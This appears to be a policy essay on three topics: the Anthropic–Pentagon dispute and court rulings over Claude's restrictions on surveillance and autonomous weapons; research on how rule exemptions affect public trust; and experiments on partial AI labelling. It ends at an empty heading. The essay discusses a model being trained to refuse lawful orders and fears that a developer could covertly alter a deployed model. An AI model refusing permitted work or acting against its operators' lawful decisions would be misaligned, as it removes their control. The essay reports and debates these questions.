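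In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

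On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the California case that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

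Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but said some uses of AI can undermine democratic values or go beyond what the technology can safely do. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the department and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

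The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two different statutes. They were the first against an American company, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a note for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown. The risk assessment, dated 2 March, called Anthropic "hostile". It came from Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

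### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under one of the statutes. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation before it. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department buys AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

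The table compares the final rulings.

| Issue | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on defence purchases | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
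| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The designation stands |

The department's account of the danger changed during the litigation. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. The government later accepted that real-time access was not its main concern, and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its moral and policy judgements into the next version. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. In Lin's view, the only remaining claim was that the department could not trust Anthropic, and she found that this claim rested largely on the company's public criticism.

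The D.C. Circuit took the risk from new versions more seriously. The department can't keep using an old model forever, and Anthropic shapes each new one through training. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be "noble" but held that the definition depends on what the company does, not why. On free speech, the majority noted that Amodei had advocated restrictions for years without retaliation and that the department acted only when the negotiations failed, according to a long extract from the opinion in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

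Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she thought it covered only deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat. If the majority is right, a company that trains its model to refuse something the department wants could meet the definition even if it announces the restriction in advance.

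The designation before the D.C. Circuit remains in force. It stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. According to a legal update, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that the parallel designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. That restriction is much narrower than the ban Hegseth had announced.

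On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported after the California ruling that the government would probably appeal.

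### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Under Hegseth's January order, any developer that has signed a contract since then should have accepted the "any lawful use" clause, though a contract could add other terms.

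OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", but he runs a competitor and had just lost the department's business. If the layer is software that refuses certain requests, it could do more than a contract clause when the supplier cannot check whether the department complies. The department could also object to the layer as it objected to Claude, on the grounds that a company's restrictions might make the model fail when soldiers need it.

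Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but they did so in a personal capacity, so their support didn't commit either company to similar terms.

### Who should decide what is lawful?

The department's main argument is that elected leaders, not a vendor, should choose among lawful military uses of AI. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders uncertain about what they can do.

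The best evidence for this argument is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander facing an incoming attack could hardly wait for the company's answer. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the company had no technical means of stopping a use it refused to approve.

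The department's other example is weaker. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which news reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

The contract also didn't take the decision away from elected leaders, because their officials could refuse its terms. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit the government could simply not buy Claude. This argument is persuasive for the department's own purchases but less persuasive for its contractors, who might build Claude into a system the department later depends on. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that the department could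 make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use. But a concern about defence systems can't justify Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and Lin found that the statute gave him no power to impose it.

The opposing argument is that "lawful" sets little limit on an agency that the law largely exempts. The Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of war still bind the department, so this is too strong as a general claim, but it is convincing for surveillance that uses bought data. Since the Defense Intelligence Agency thinks it can buy Americans' phone locations without a warrant, an "all lawful uses" clause would let it run Claude on the location histories of everyone in an American city. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would presumably forbid this, but President Trump's ban on unlawful surveillance would not.

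The argument also holds to some extent for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on them is only department policy, so the new version Trump has ordered does not need a vote in Congress. A contract that refers only to the law therefore gives the supplier no protection if the department loosens its policy.

Anthropic's restrictions had large gaps too. The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, so the department could have used Claude to analyse intelligence on millions of foreigners. The two sides could also have disagreed about how many people an agency must watch before surveillance becomes "mass", and Anthropic would not have seen the prompts that could have settled the question.

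### Why contracts are a weak substitute for law

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend either use, which makes its refusal of the restrictions harder to explain, unless it wanted to keep its options open or objected on principle. Either reason is understandable, but a later secretary can change a stated intention. A contractual ban is firmer, though still much weaker than a statute.

Contracts are mostly private, and much of what the public knows about Anthropic's defence terms comes from leaks and the lawsuits. If an analyst using Claude wrongly flagged an American, that person would probably not know that the analyst had broken the usage policy, and normally could not sue over a contract between two companies.

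The parties can also rewrite a contract without anyone else's approval. During a few months of negotiation, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions on defence work. Even if Anthropic had won every argument in court, the department could still have moved to a supplier with looser terms, because Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons or surveillance.

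Refusing government demands can be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect. It could afford two lawsuits, but a start-up with one large defence customer would probably accept the department's terms. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic warned that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

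Suppliers could train models to refuse forbidden uses to try to make their limits harder to ignore. But the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's ability to shape Claude through training as part of the security risk, so a more effective restriction may give the department a stronger case for excluding the supplier. The possibility that a company could train a model to refuse a legitimate order as easily as an abusive one is also a good reason not to leave such decisions to developers.

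A statute against AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans would avoid many of these problems. It would bind the department no matter which company supplied the model, and Congress could give cleared inspectors access to the prompts and logs that suppliers can't see.

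## What unequal rules do to trust in authorities

Exemptions could reduce public trust in police and security agencies even if the agencies never abuse them. This concern rests mainly on the theory of procedural justice, which the American psychologist Tom Tyler has developed since 1990. According to the theory, people judge an authority largely by how it makes decisions, not only by whether they like the result. They look for a chance to give their side, neutral application of the rules, respectful treatment and signs that the authority means well. An authority that meets these standards gains legitimacy, meaning that people feel they ought to accept its decisions. *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing* (Tyler et al., 2015) argues that decades of relying mainly on punishment did not solve the problem of public trust in the police and courts.

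### What the theory predicts for exemptions

Rules can be neutral and still treat people differently. Most drivers accept that an ambulance may cross a red light, because they know the reason and it applies to any ambulance in an emergency. The theory therefore predicts that people will tolerate an AI exemption if the law states it openly, gives a good reason for it and limits it to cases where the reason applies.

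People who discover a hidden exemption learn both that the agency had looser rules and that it kept quiet about them, so they should lose more trust than if the agency had announced the exemption at the start.

*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes an experiment in which respondents received randomly assigned justifications for a government's decision to negotiate in secret. People generally disliked the secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when it helped the government avoid criticism at home. By analogy, people might accept that the EU's closed register hides where police use face matching, but object that it omits the summaries of impact assessments, which are more likely to embarrass the police than to help criminals.

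Most evidence for procedural justice doesn't concern exemptions in legislation. *Policing and procedural justice*, a review of 46 studies, found that people who thought the police had treated them fairly also trusted the police more. But 28 of those studies concerned encounters between police and citizens, and the other 18 concerned decisions inside police organisations. People can judge an officer's manner when they are stopped in the street, but hardly anyone ever encounters Article 2 of the AI Act.

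Fairness may also matter less than results. *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply*, an Australian survey from the first eight months of the pandemic, found that trust in government was almost three times as strongly associated with the government's perceived effectiveness as with the perceived fairness of the police. Neither perception necessarily causes trust, since people who already trust a government probably rate everything it does more kindly. Still, a security service could probably retain much of the public's trust despite unequal rules if people believe it keeps them safe.

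### The Cummings affair

The closest real-world evidence comes from Britain's first coronavirus lockdown. On 22 May 2020 two newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's senior aide, had travelled 420 km to a family estate with his child and his wife, who had suspected Covid-19. Other senior figures had broken the lockdown rules too, but Cummings was the first who did not immediately apologise and resign.

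Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020), in *The Cummings effect*, analysed 220,755 surveys that 40,597 people completed between 24 April and 11 June. Respondents rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. People in England rated the UK government, while people in Scotland and Wales rated their devolved governments. In England the average fell by about 0.4 points between 21 and 25 May, according to The Herald. Scotland and Wales had no similar fall.

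The researchers also found that confidence in the health service and in supplies of food and medicine did not drop in England, so general pessimism doesn't explain the fall in confidence in the government. That confidence had still not recovered by 17 June.

These comparisons make it hard to doubt that the affair caused the sudden drop, but they don't show which part of it was responsible. People may have objected to the journey, to the government's defence of Cummings or to his keeping his job. A different kind of scandal might have hurt the government just as much. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the lack of sanctions had contributed to a feeling that there was "one law for them", but added that trust in England was already lower and that this may have been a "last straw". That autumn, Fancourt named perceived mismanagement and high case numbers as possible reasons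 for the longer decline, along with the Cummings scandal, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Significant rise of 'no confidence' in government's handling of COVID-19*.

The evidence that the affair changed behaviour is weaker. People were already following the guidelines less, and the gap between England and the other two nations widened over the next three weeks. But England was easing its lockdown sooner, which could have widened the gap anyway.

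An AI exemption differs from the Cummings case because a legislature writes it into the rule in advance, whereas the public thought Cummings had broken a rule. Everyone also knew the lockdown rules and was giving something up to follow them, which is not true of rules on AI. The study is therefore a better guide to what happens when an agency breaks a rule that binds it, as Hungarian police would have done if they had matched marchers' faces in real time.

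The affair does resemble one kind of exemption. In a televised statement on 25 May, Cummings said the rules allowed for exceptional circumstances when people were looking after small children. He had decided for himself that an exception covered him, and the public learned of it only after newspapers reported what he had done. Confidence fell fastest around the day of that statement. This may be because more people were paying attention, but the explanation didn't restore their confidence. The public could react similarly if a police force claimed a national security exemption only after journalists discovered its software.

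### Experiments on unequal enforcement

Experiments can isolate unequal enforcement from the other features of a scandal, and their results are less favourable to the theory. Columbus, Feld and colleagues had 1,038 people play an online game in groups of six for *Behavioural Responses to Unfair Institutions* (2023). In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points each and were required to put at least 5 into a shared pot, which the game tripled and divided equally. The researchers randomly assigned players in most groups to a red or a blue team. In the fair version, every player had a 20% chance of being audited in each round. In the biased version, red players had a 30% chance and blue players 10%, and everyone knew this.

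Players followed the rule less under biased audits than under fair ones. But the researchers were surprised to find no evidence that bias reduced trust. Resentment may not explain the drop in compliance, because the biased audits gave blue players less reason to fear a fine.

Columbus and colleagues measured trust in other players, not in whoever ran the audits. The team colours also meant nothing outside the game, while police and citizens have a long history together. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that unequal enforcement damages trust between people within a few minutes, but it doesn't show whether people would trust a regulator that fined companies and spared ministries.

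Another experiment tested whether disclosing an unequal rule changes how people respond to it. Kogler, Olsen and colleagues, in *The effect of transparent unequal penalty rates on safety compliance*, asked 666 people in Britain to play the owner of a toy company and decide how much to spend on required safety measures. In one version of the rules, a small company that an auditor caught underspending paid a fine of 50% of the amount it had saved, while a big company paid 150%. The higher fine made owners of big companies comply more, but the effect was weaker when they knew that small companies paid a lower rate.

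This suggests that a technology company might take a labelling rule less seriously if it knew the state broadcaster escaped punishment for breaking it. However, the experiment disclosed the two rates but did not test whether a good reason for the difference would have helped. It also measured compliance rather than trust, and a company can lose respect for a rule without thinking less of the authority behind it.

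A six-country experiment measured trust in regulators. According to IDP, a Brazilian university, participants read short descriptions of agencies responsible for food safety, finance and data protection, with randomly varied details about how each agency enforced its rules. These details had no overall effect on trust. Strict and punitive enforcement raised trust slightly, but not consistently across countries and fields. The experiment is only indirect evidence on exemptions, because it varied how tough the agencies were and not whom they spared. But it suggests that most people don't base their trust in an agency on the details of how it enforces rules.

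### When the Chinese state punishes its own

Chinese research addresses the opposite question of whether a government gains trust by enforcing rules against its own officials. President Xi Jinping began an anti-corruption campaign after taking power in 2012, and by October 2017 the authorities had investigated 350,000 officials. Xi said the aim was to win the people's support.

Wang and Dickson, in *How corruption investigations undermine regime support*, found that more corruption investigations in China reduced support for the central Communist Party. They used face-to-face interviews in the same 49 places, with 3,874 people in 2010 and 4,128 in 2014, and compared how support changed in provinces with many investigations and in provinces with few. Every additional 200 investigations, roughly the provincial average, reduced support by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Support had not followed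 this pattern between 2008 and 2010, before the campaign, which makes it less likely that support was already changing differently across these provinces.

Support fell among people who had thought officials were honest. Those who already thought officials were corrupt did not change their views, presumably because the news didn't surprise them. Some people may instead have seen the investigations as a purge of Xi's rivals. Wang and Dickson can't rule this out, but support fell no more in the home provinces of central officials who came under investigation than it did elsewhere.

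Every province had some investigations, so the study could only compare provinces that had more with those that had fewer. It does not show that the campaign as a whole reduced support for the party. Other research on the campaign has found that political trust rose, though less among civil servants and better educated people. The effect may also change over time. Pan, Shu and Ye write in *Exploring the dynamics of corruption perceptions in sustained anti-corruption campaigns* that investigations seem at first to make people think corruption is worse, and later to make them think it has fallen.

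If AI rules work the same way, a government that publishes its own agencies' violations may lose some trust before it gains any. This loss would probably be smaller than the one from exposing corruption, because taking bribes is much easier to condemn than failing to file a facial recognition system. Wang and Dickson's findings suggest one reason the Chinese internet regulator's notices name no official accounts as offenders. Lower trust would not be bad in itself if people had thought too well of the agencies.

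A survey experiment suggests that Chinese citizens can value consistent enforcement even when the law doesn't limit the country's leaders. Fu, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?*, surveyed 1,040 urban residents in 2021. Respondents considered the government more legitimate if it invested in professional training for law enforcement, and more legitimate still if it responded to public inquiries. These gains did not depend on the government accepting legal checks on the party leadership. This is evidence against the view that exempting leaders from the law ruins trust in all the authorities below them. However, urban residents under one-party rule may expect less of the law than voters in Sweden or the United States.

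### Secrecy can impress people

Some research suggests that secrecy can raise people's opinion of the state. *The Secrecy Heuristic* found in three experiments on American foreign policy that people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. Participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information. They also judged government documents to be of higher quality when the researchers described them as secret.

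*Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, an article by the researchers in The New York Times, reports that people tend to consider a national security decision wiser if they think it rests on secret information. One of the experiments used two real policy papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. Both papers had become public under the Freedom of Information Act, so they were secret only in the descriptions that participants read.

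Partial secrecy can have a similar effect. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on statements by unnamed officials. Such statements can increase support for using military force because people infer that the operation is likely to succeed.

People may therefore more readily believe an intelligence service that says a classified AI system identified a terrorist than a police force that published its error rates. That helps explain how an agency can keep public confidence without being open. But these experiments measured how people judged the quality of information and decisions, and whether they supported military action, not whether they trust an agency that follows looser rules than everyone else. A person could think secret intelligence is excellent and still want a judge to check how the service obtained it.

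We also can't tell from this effect whether the confidence is justified, since participants rated the same paper more highly because of a word attached to it.

### Public support for police facial recognition

British surveys show wide support for police use of facial recognition, one of the most contested official uses of AI. In January 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports that 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it. *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, an Ipsos poll of 970 people in February 2026, found that 64% backed a government plan for more vans with live face matching and 17% opposed it.

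People also seem willing to give the police more freedom than companies. Biometric Update's *Brits support police use of biometrics technology but only if its regulated* describes a 2024 Alan Turing Institute survey that found support for the police using biometric systems but scepticism about private organisations. About 60% backed live matching to find suspects in a crowd. This weakens the argument that people will see any special treatment for the police as unfair.

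This support is conditional, though. In the Home Office survey, only 24% thought live matching was always acceptable for finding suspects, while another 35% thought it usually was. Support was strongest for using it against terrorism, murder and sexual violence. It also varied by place, from 81% for airports to 64% for protests and 37% for residential streets. In the Turing survey, only 29% were comfortable with biometric lie detection, which the AI Act lets police use. These answers fit a conditional exception with a list of serious crimes, like the one in Article 5 of the AI Act, much better than the exclusion of a whole field from the law.

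People can also support a technology without trusting those who use it. Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray surveyed 1,001 people in England and Wales in January 2026 and reported the results on the University of Reading's research blog. Almost 80% were comfortable with police using facial recognition to look for people on watchlists, about the same as in 2020. But only around 55% trusted the police to use it responsibly, down from 63%. The earlier survey covered the whole UK, which might explain a little of the difference, but an eight-point fall is unlikely to be sampling error. Neither survey shows why trust fell, and nothing connects the fall to exemptions.

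British people appear to have mixed feelings about openness. In a February 2025 survey of 3,216 people, commissioned by the UK data protection regulator and published in Revealing Reality's *ICO Biometrics Report*, seven in ten wanted police to announce when and where they use live matching. But when they had to choose, 61% put effectiveness ahead of transparency. The question included a warning that people who saw a sign might cover their faces or avoid the area, so it presented openness mainly as a drawback. It didn't offer the option of having an inspector or a judge check the police in private, which would reduce effectiveness much less.

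These surveys asked about the police, so they are a poor guide to opinion on the armed forces and intelligence services, which have the widest exemptions and whose use of AI most people will never see.

### People with more reason to worry

National averages mostly reflect people who have little trouble with the police. The Home Office found that white, heterosexual and older respondents were more likely to support police facial recognition, while Black and LGB+ respondents, men, graduates and people under 35 were more likely to oppose it. Ethnic minority respondents were also more likely to say they would avoid, or consider avoiding, an area where police were using live facial recognition. The Home Office cautions that other factors may explain these differences.

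The evidence is mixed, as Revealing Reality found fairly similar levels of comfort across demographic groups. But both surveys included few Black respondents (207 in the Home Office's), which makes the size of any gap hard to measure. In a 2019 survey of 4,109 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, 46% of the public but 56% of people from minority ethnic groups wanted a right to opt out of facial recognition, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*. Opinions may have changed since then.

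Trust in the police divides opinion on facial recognition more sharply than anything discussed above. In the Home Office survey, 81% of those who trusted the police completely supported facial recognition, compared with 30% of those who did not trust them at all. In a discussion Revealing Reality held with people who had been through the criminal justice system, one participant said that "the police don't care and don't follow the rules". Someone who believes this is unlikely to care much whether the law exempts the police.

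Their suspicion has some basis. POST, the British parliament's science research office, reports that in 2025 tests, a commonly used program for searching recordings made more false matches for Black and Asian faces. It also reports that the technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. But live matching by London's Metropolitan Police produced only 10 false alerts out of 2,077 in 2024–25. Two official inquiries have called that force institutionally racist, and Columbus and colleagues note that London's ethnic minority communities have little trust in it.

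Publishing the reasons for an exemption may not be enough in communities with a long history of distrusting the police. For these communities, *Rebuilding trust between police & communities through procedural justice & reconciliation* (O'Brien and Tyler, 2020) proposes combining fair treatment with efforts at reconciliation.

### Few people know the rules

Very few of these supporters know what the law says. Only about 10% of Ritchie and Gray's respondents felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when facial recognition is used. In the Home Office survey, 11% had never heard of police using it. In 2025, King's College London surveyed over 2,000 adults with the campaign group Liberty. The resulting study, *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, found that many people did not realise how little regulation there was. Britain has no act of parliament specifically about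 police facial recognition, although data protection and human rights law apply.

Revealing Reality's respondents showed the same uncertainty. While 48% thought the rules on police use were adequate, 38% neither agreed nor disagreed. 91% thought all UK police forces should follow the same rules, but only 42% believed that they did. This suggests that people care about consistency when asked about it, but the question only compared police forces with each other, so it doesn't show that people want the same rules for police and shops.

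People might withdraw their support for police facial recognition if they learned more. In a 2026 poll for Liberty, more than four in ten said police should use it only once laws regulate it. Liberty campaigns for such laws, but a government consultation on a new legal framework suggests ministers also see a need for clearer rules.

More information can also reassure people. Revealing Reality asked respondents about a phone app that lets an officer photograph someone in the street and check the face against a watchlist. It then told them when officers could use the app, for example when a suspect refused to give a name. After reading this, 52% said they felt more comfortable and 7% less comfortable. This supports the prediction that people will accept a power with clear, stated limits. But these respondents were learning about limits on the police, and they might react very differently to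 learning that a law's limits don't apply to an agency at all.

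## What people believe when only some AI content is labelled

An AI label should make people doubt the labelled picture. It may also make them trust the unlabelled pictures around it, because viewers can take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. A ministry or army exempt from labelling its AI images could benefit from this effect whenever those images appear in a feed alongside other people's labelled ones.

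In a 2020 study of fact-checking, Pennycook and colleagues reported that putting warnings on some fake headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the headlines without warnings, perhaps because readers assumed those had passed a check.

### An experiment with half the AI images labelled

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether the same thing happens with AI images. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 invented posts each, mostly about politics. Six posts used real news photographs and six used images made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding up a Palestinian flag in the ring. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had happened, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

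A control group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. The label read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in an image by 0.091 and the "Misleading" label by 0.093, so the wording made practically no difference.

Unlabelled images gained 0.019 once a participant had seen a label on another post, about a fifth of the size of the labels' direct effect. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.031.

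Real photographs may account for most of this gain. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed the two kinds of picture separately, the gain was 0.024 for real photographs and only 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two wasn't significant either. The experiment therefore leaves open whether labels make people more likely to believe unlabelled fakes, which is what matters most for an exempt agency. If labels only increase belief in real photographs, the side effect is mostly harmless.

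### How many exempt images would cancel the benefit?

These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a law exempts a share *e* of all AI images and that everyone else labels theirs. Compared with a feed that has no labels at all, the average change in belief in AI images is:

−0.091(1 − *e*) + 0.019*e* = −0.091 + 0.110*e*

This equals zero when *e* is 0.091 ÷ 0.110, or about 0.83. With the lower gain of 0.011, the break-even point is about 0.89.

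| Share of AI images exempt | Average change if exempt images gain 0.019 | Average change if they gain 0.011 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.091 | −0.091 |
| 10% | −0.080 | −0.081 |
| 50% | −0.036 | −0.040 |
| 83% | 0 | −0.006 |
| 89% | +0.007 | 0 |

On these numbers, labelling reduces belief in AI images overall unless about five in six of them go unlabelled. State bodies surely publish a far smaller share of AI images than that, so exempting them would not by itself defeat a labelling law.

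People believe exempt images more when other publishers label theirs, even if average belief in AI images falls. Whatever share of AI images is exempt, belief in each exempt image is 0.019 higher than it would be if no images were labelled, and 0.110 higher than if that image carried a label. If the state were exempt and made one AI image in a hundred, average belief in AI images would fall by 0.090, while belief in the state's own images would rise.

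Many AI-generated images also go unlabelled where no legal exemption applies. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The platforms labelled 61% of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin, but only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in sensitive contexts. If two-thirds of deepfakes go unlabelled, the formula gives an average change of −0.017. Labelling would still help, but a further exemption would reduce that small benefit.

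### Weak points in the calculation

The formula holds both effects constant whatever the exempt share, which can't be entirely right, because it would still give a gain of 0.019 if every AI image were exempt and there were no labels to cause it. The gain probably depends on how complete viewers think the labelling is. Where nearly every AI image is labelled, people have better reason to treat a missing label as proof that an image isn't AI-generated, so a small group of exempt publishers might gain more than 0.019. Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled half of the AI images in both groups, so their data can't show how the effect changes with the exempt share.

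The effect of a label also varied a lot between pictures. Labels lowered average belief in the Tyson picture from 0.39 to about 0.25. They lowered belief in a picture of British police and imams by only 0.02 to 0.04, because hardly anyone believed it even without a label. Labels can lower belief most when a fake is convincing, and a government that wanted to deceive people would presumably use a convincing one. An exemption could therefore help such a government more than the average effect of labels suggests.

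The figure of −0.091 compares labelled images with all unlabelled AI images, including some that people saw after a label on another post. The effect relative to a feed without any labels is therefore probably a little smaller, but correcting for this would lower the break-even point by only a percentage point or two. The choice of study changes the break-even point more. In the first of Pennycook's headline experiments, the gain for unmarked headlines was about a third of the warning's effect, which would put the break-even point at about 74%.

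The researchers blurred the account names to keep the accounts' reputations from influencing the answers. This is the biggest limitation for this subject, because an official picture comes with the name of a ministry or an army, which would make some viewers believe it more and others less. The participants were also young and well educated, with an average age of 31, and only four were 65 or older.

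Explaining the labelling policy may not remove the effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work on credibility warnings in which unmarked items gained credibility even after researchers had explained the policy to participants. A government that announces an exemption in its official gazette therefore shouldn't assume that viewers will take the exemption into account when they see unlabelled content. A notice on the exempt account itself might work better, but it would be close to a label.

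### Labels as a shortcut for truth

An AI label indicates how a picture was made, but many people seem to treat it as evidence of whether the story is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 24 news posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU and asked whether the claim in each was true. Half of the posts used AI images and half used human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One false post, for example, used a human-made picture to report an unknown animal species at Chernobyl.

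The control group saw no labels. A second group saw labels on all 12 AI images. In a third group, four AI images were missing their labels and four human-made images were wrongly labelled as AI. The table compares the control group with the other two combined.

| Type of post | Effect of labels on correct answers |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Up from 82.1% to 84.9% |
| True claim, AI image | Down (p < 0.001) |
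| False claim, human-made image | Down (p = 0.002) |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change (p = 0.74) |

The low p-values mean that chance alone would rarely produce differences like these, but they don't show how large the two declines were. The one gain was a modest 28 more correct answers per thousand. Overall, the groups with labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 on a standard measure of that ability, compared with 0.47 for the control group.

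The result for false claims with human-made images matters for official propaganda. A ministry that posts a real photograph of an old riot and says it happened yesterday needs no exemption, because AI labelling rules don't cover the photograph. If Höltervennhoff and colleagues are right, AI labels on other people's images make this kind of deception slightly more effective.

The third group comes closest to a system with exemptions. Its members spotted fewer false claims with AI images than the group that saw a label on every AI image, apparently because they trusted unlabelled posts. This is good evidence that people doubt a fake less when it has no label. It is weaker evidence that partial labelling makes an unlabelled fake more believable than it would be with no labels anywhere, since the comparison was with complete labelling.

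People were also bad at telling whether labels were missing. In the group that saw every AI image labelled, 67% thought some had gone unlabelled, compared with 72% in the group where this was true. The question itself may have prompted the suspicion. Even so, people who can't reliably tell whether labels are missing are unlikely to work out for themselves that a particular ministry is exempt.

### Written text

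Labels seem to do less for text than for images. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments raised support by almost 10 points out of 100 on average, and the label did not significantly change that increase or how accurate people thought the message was.

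Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. A note saying that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale but did not change support for the policy. Gallegos and colleagues may have found a different result on accuracy partly because they called their AI an "expert", which could have offset people's doubts.

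Both experiments suggest that labelling text as AI-written does little to make it less persuasive. The EU's exception for AI-written text that an editor has checked may therefore harm readers less than an exception for realistic images would. Readers may still want to know who or what wrote an article, even if the answer doesn't change their minds about the policy.

Wang and colleagues also found that the label did not make people more worried about misinformation in general. This counts against an argument governments could make for an exemption, that labelling official material would make the public suspicious of everything.

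### When a trusted institution uses AI images

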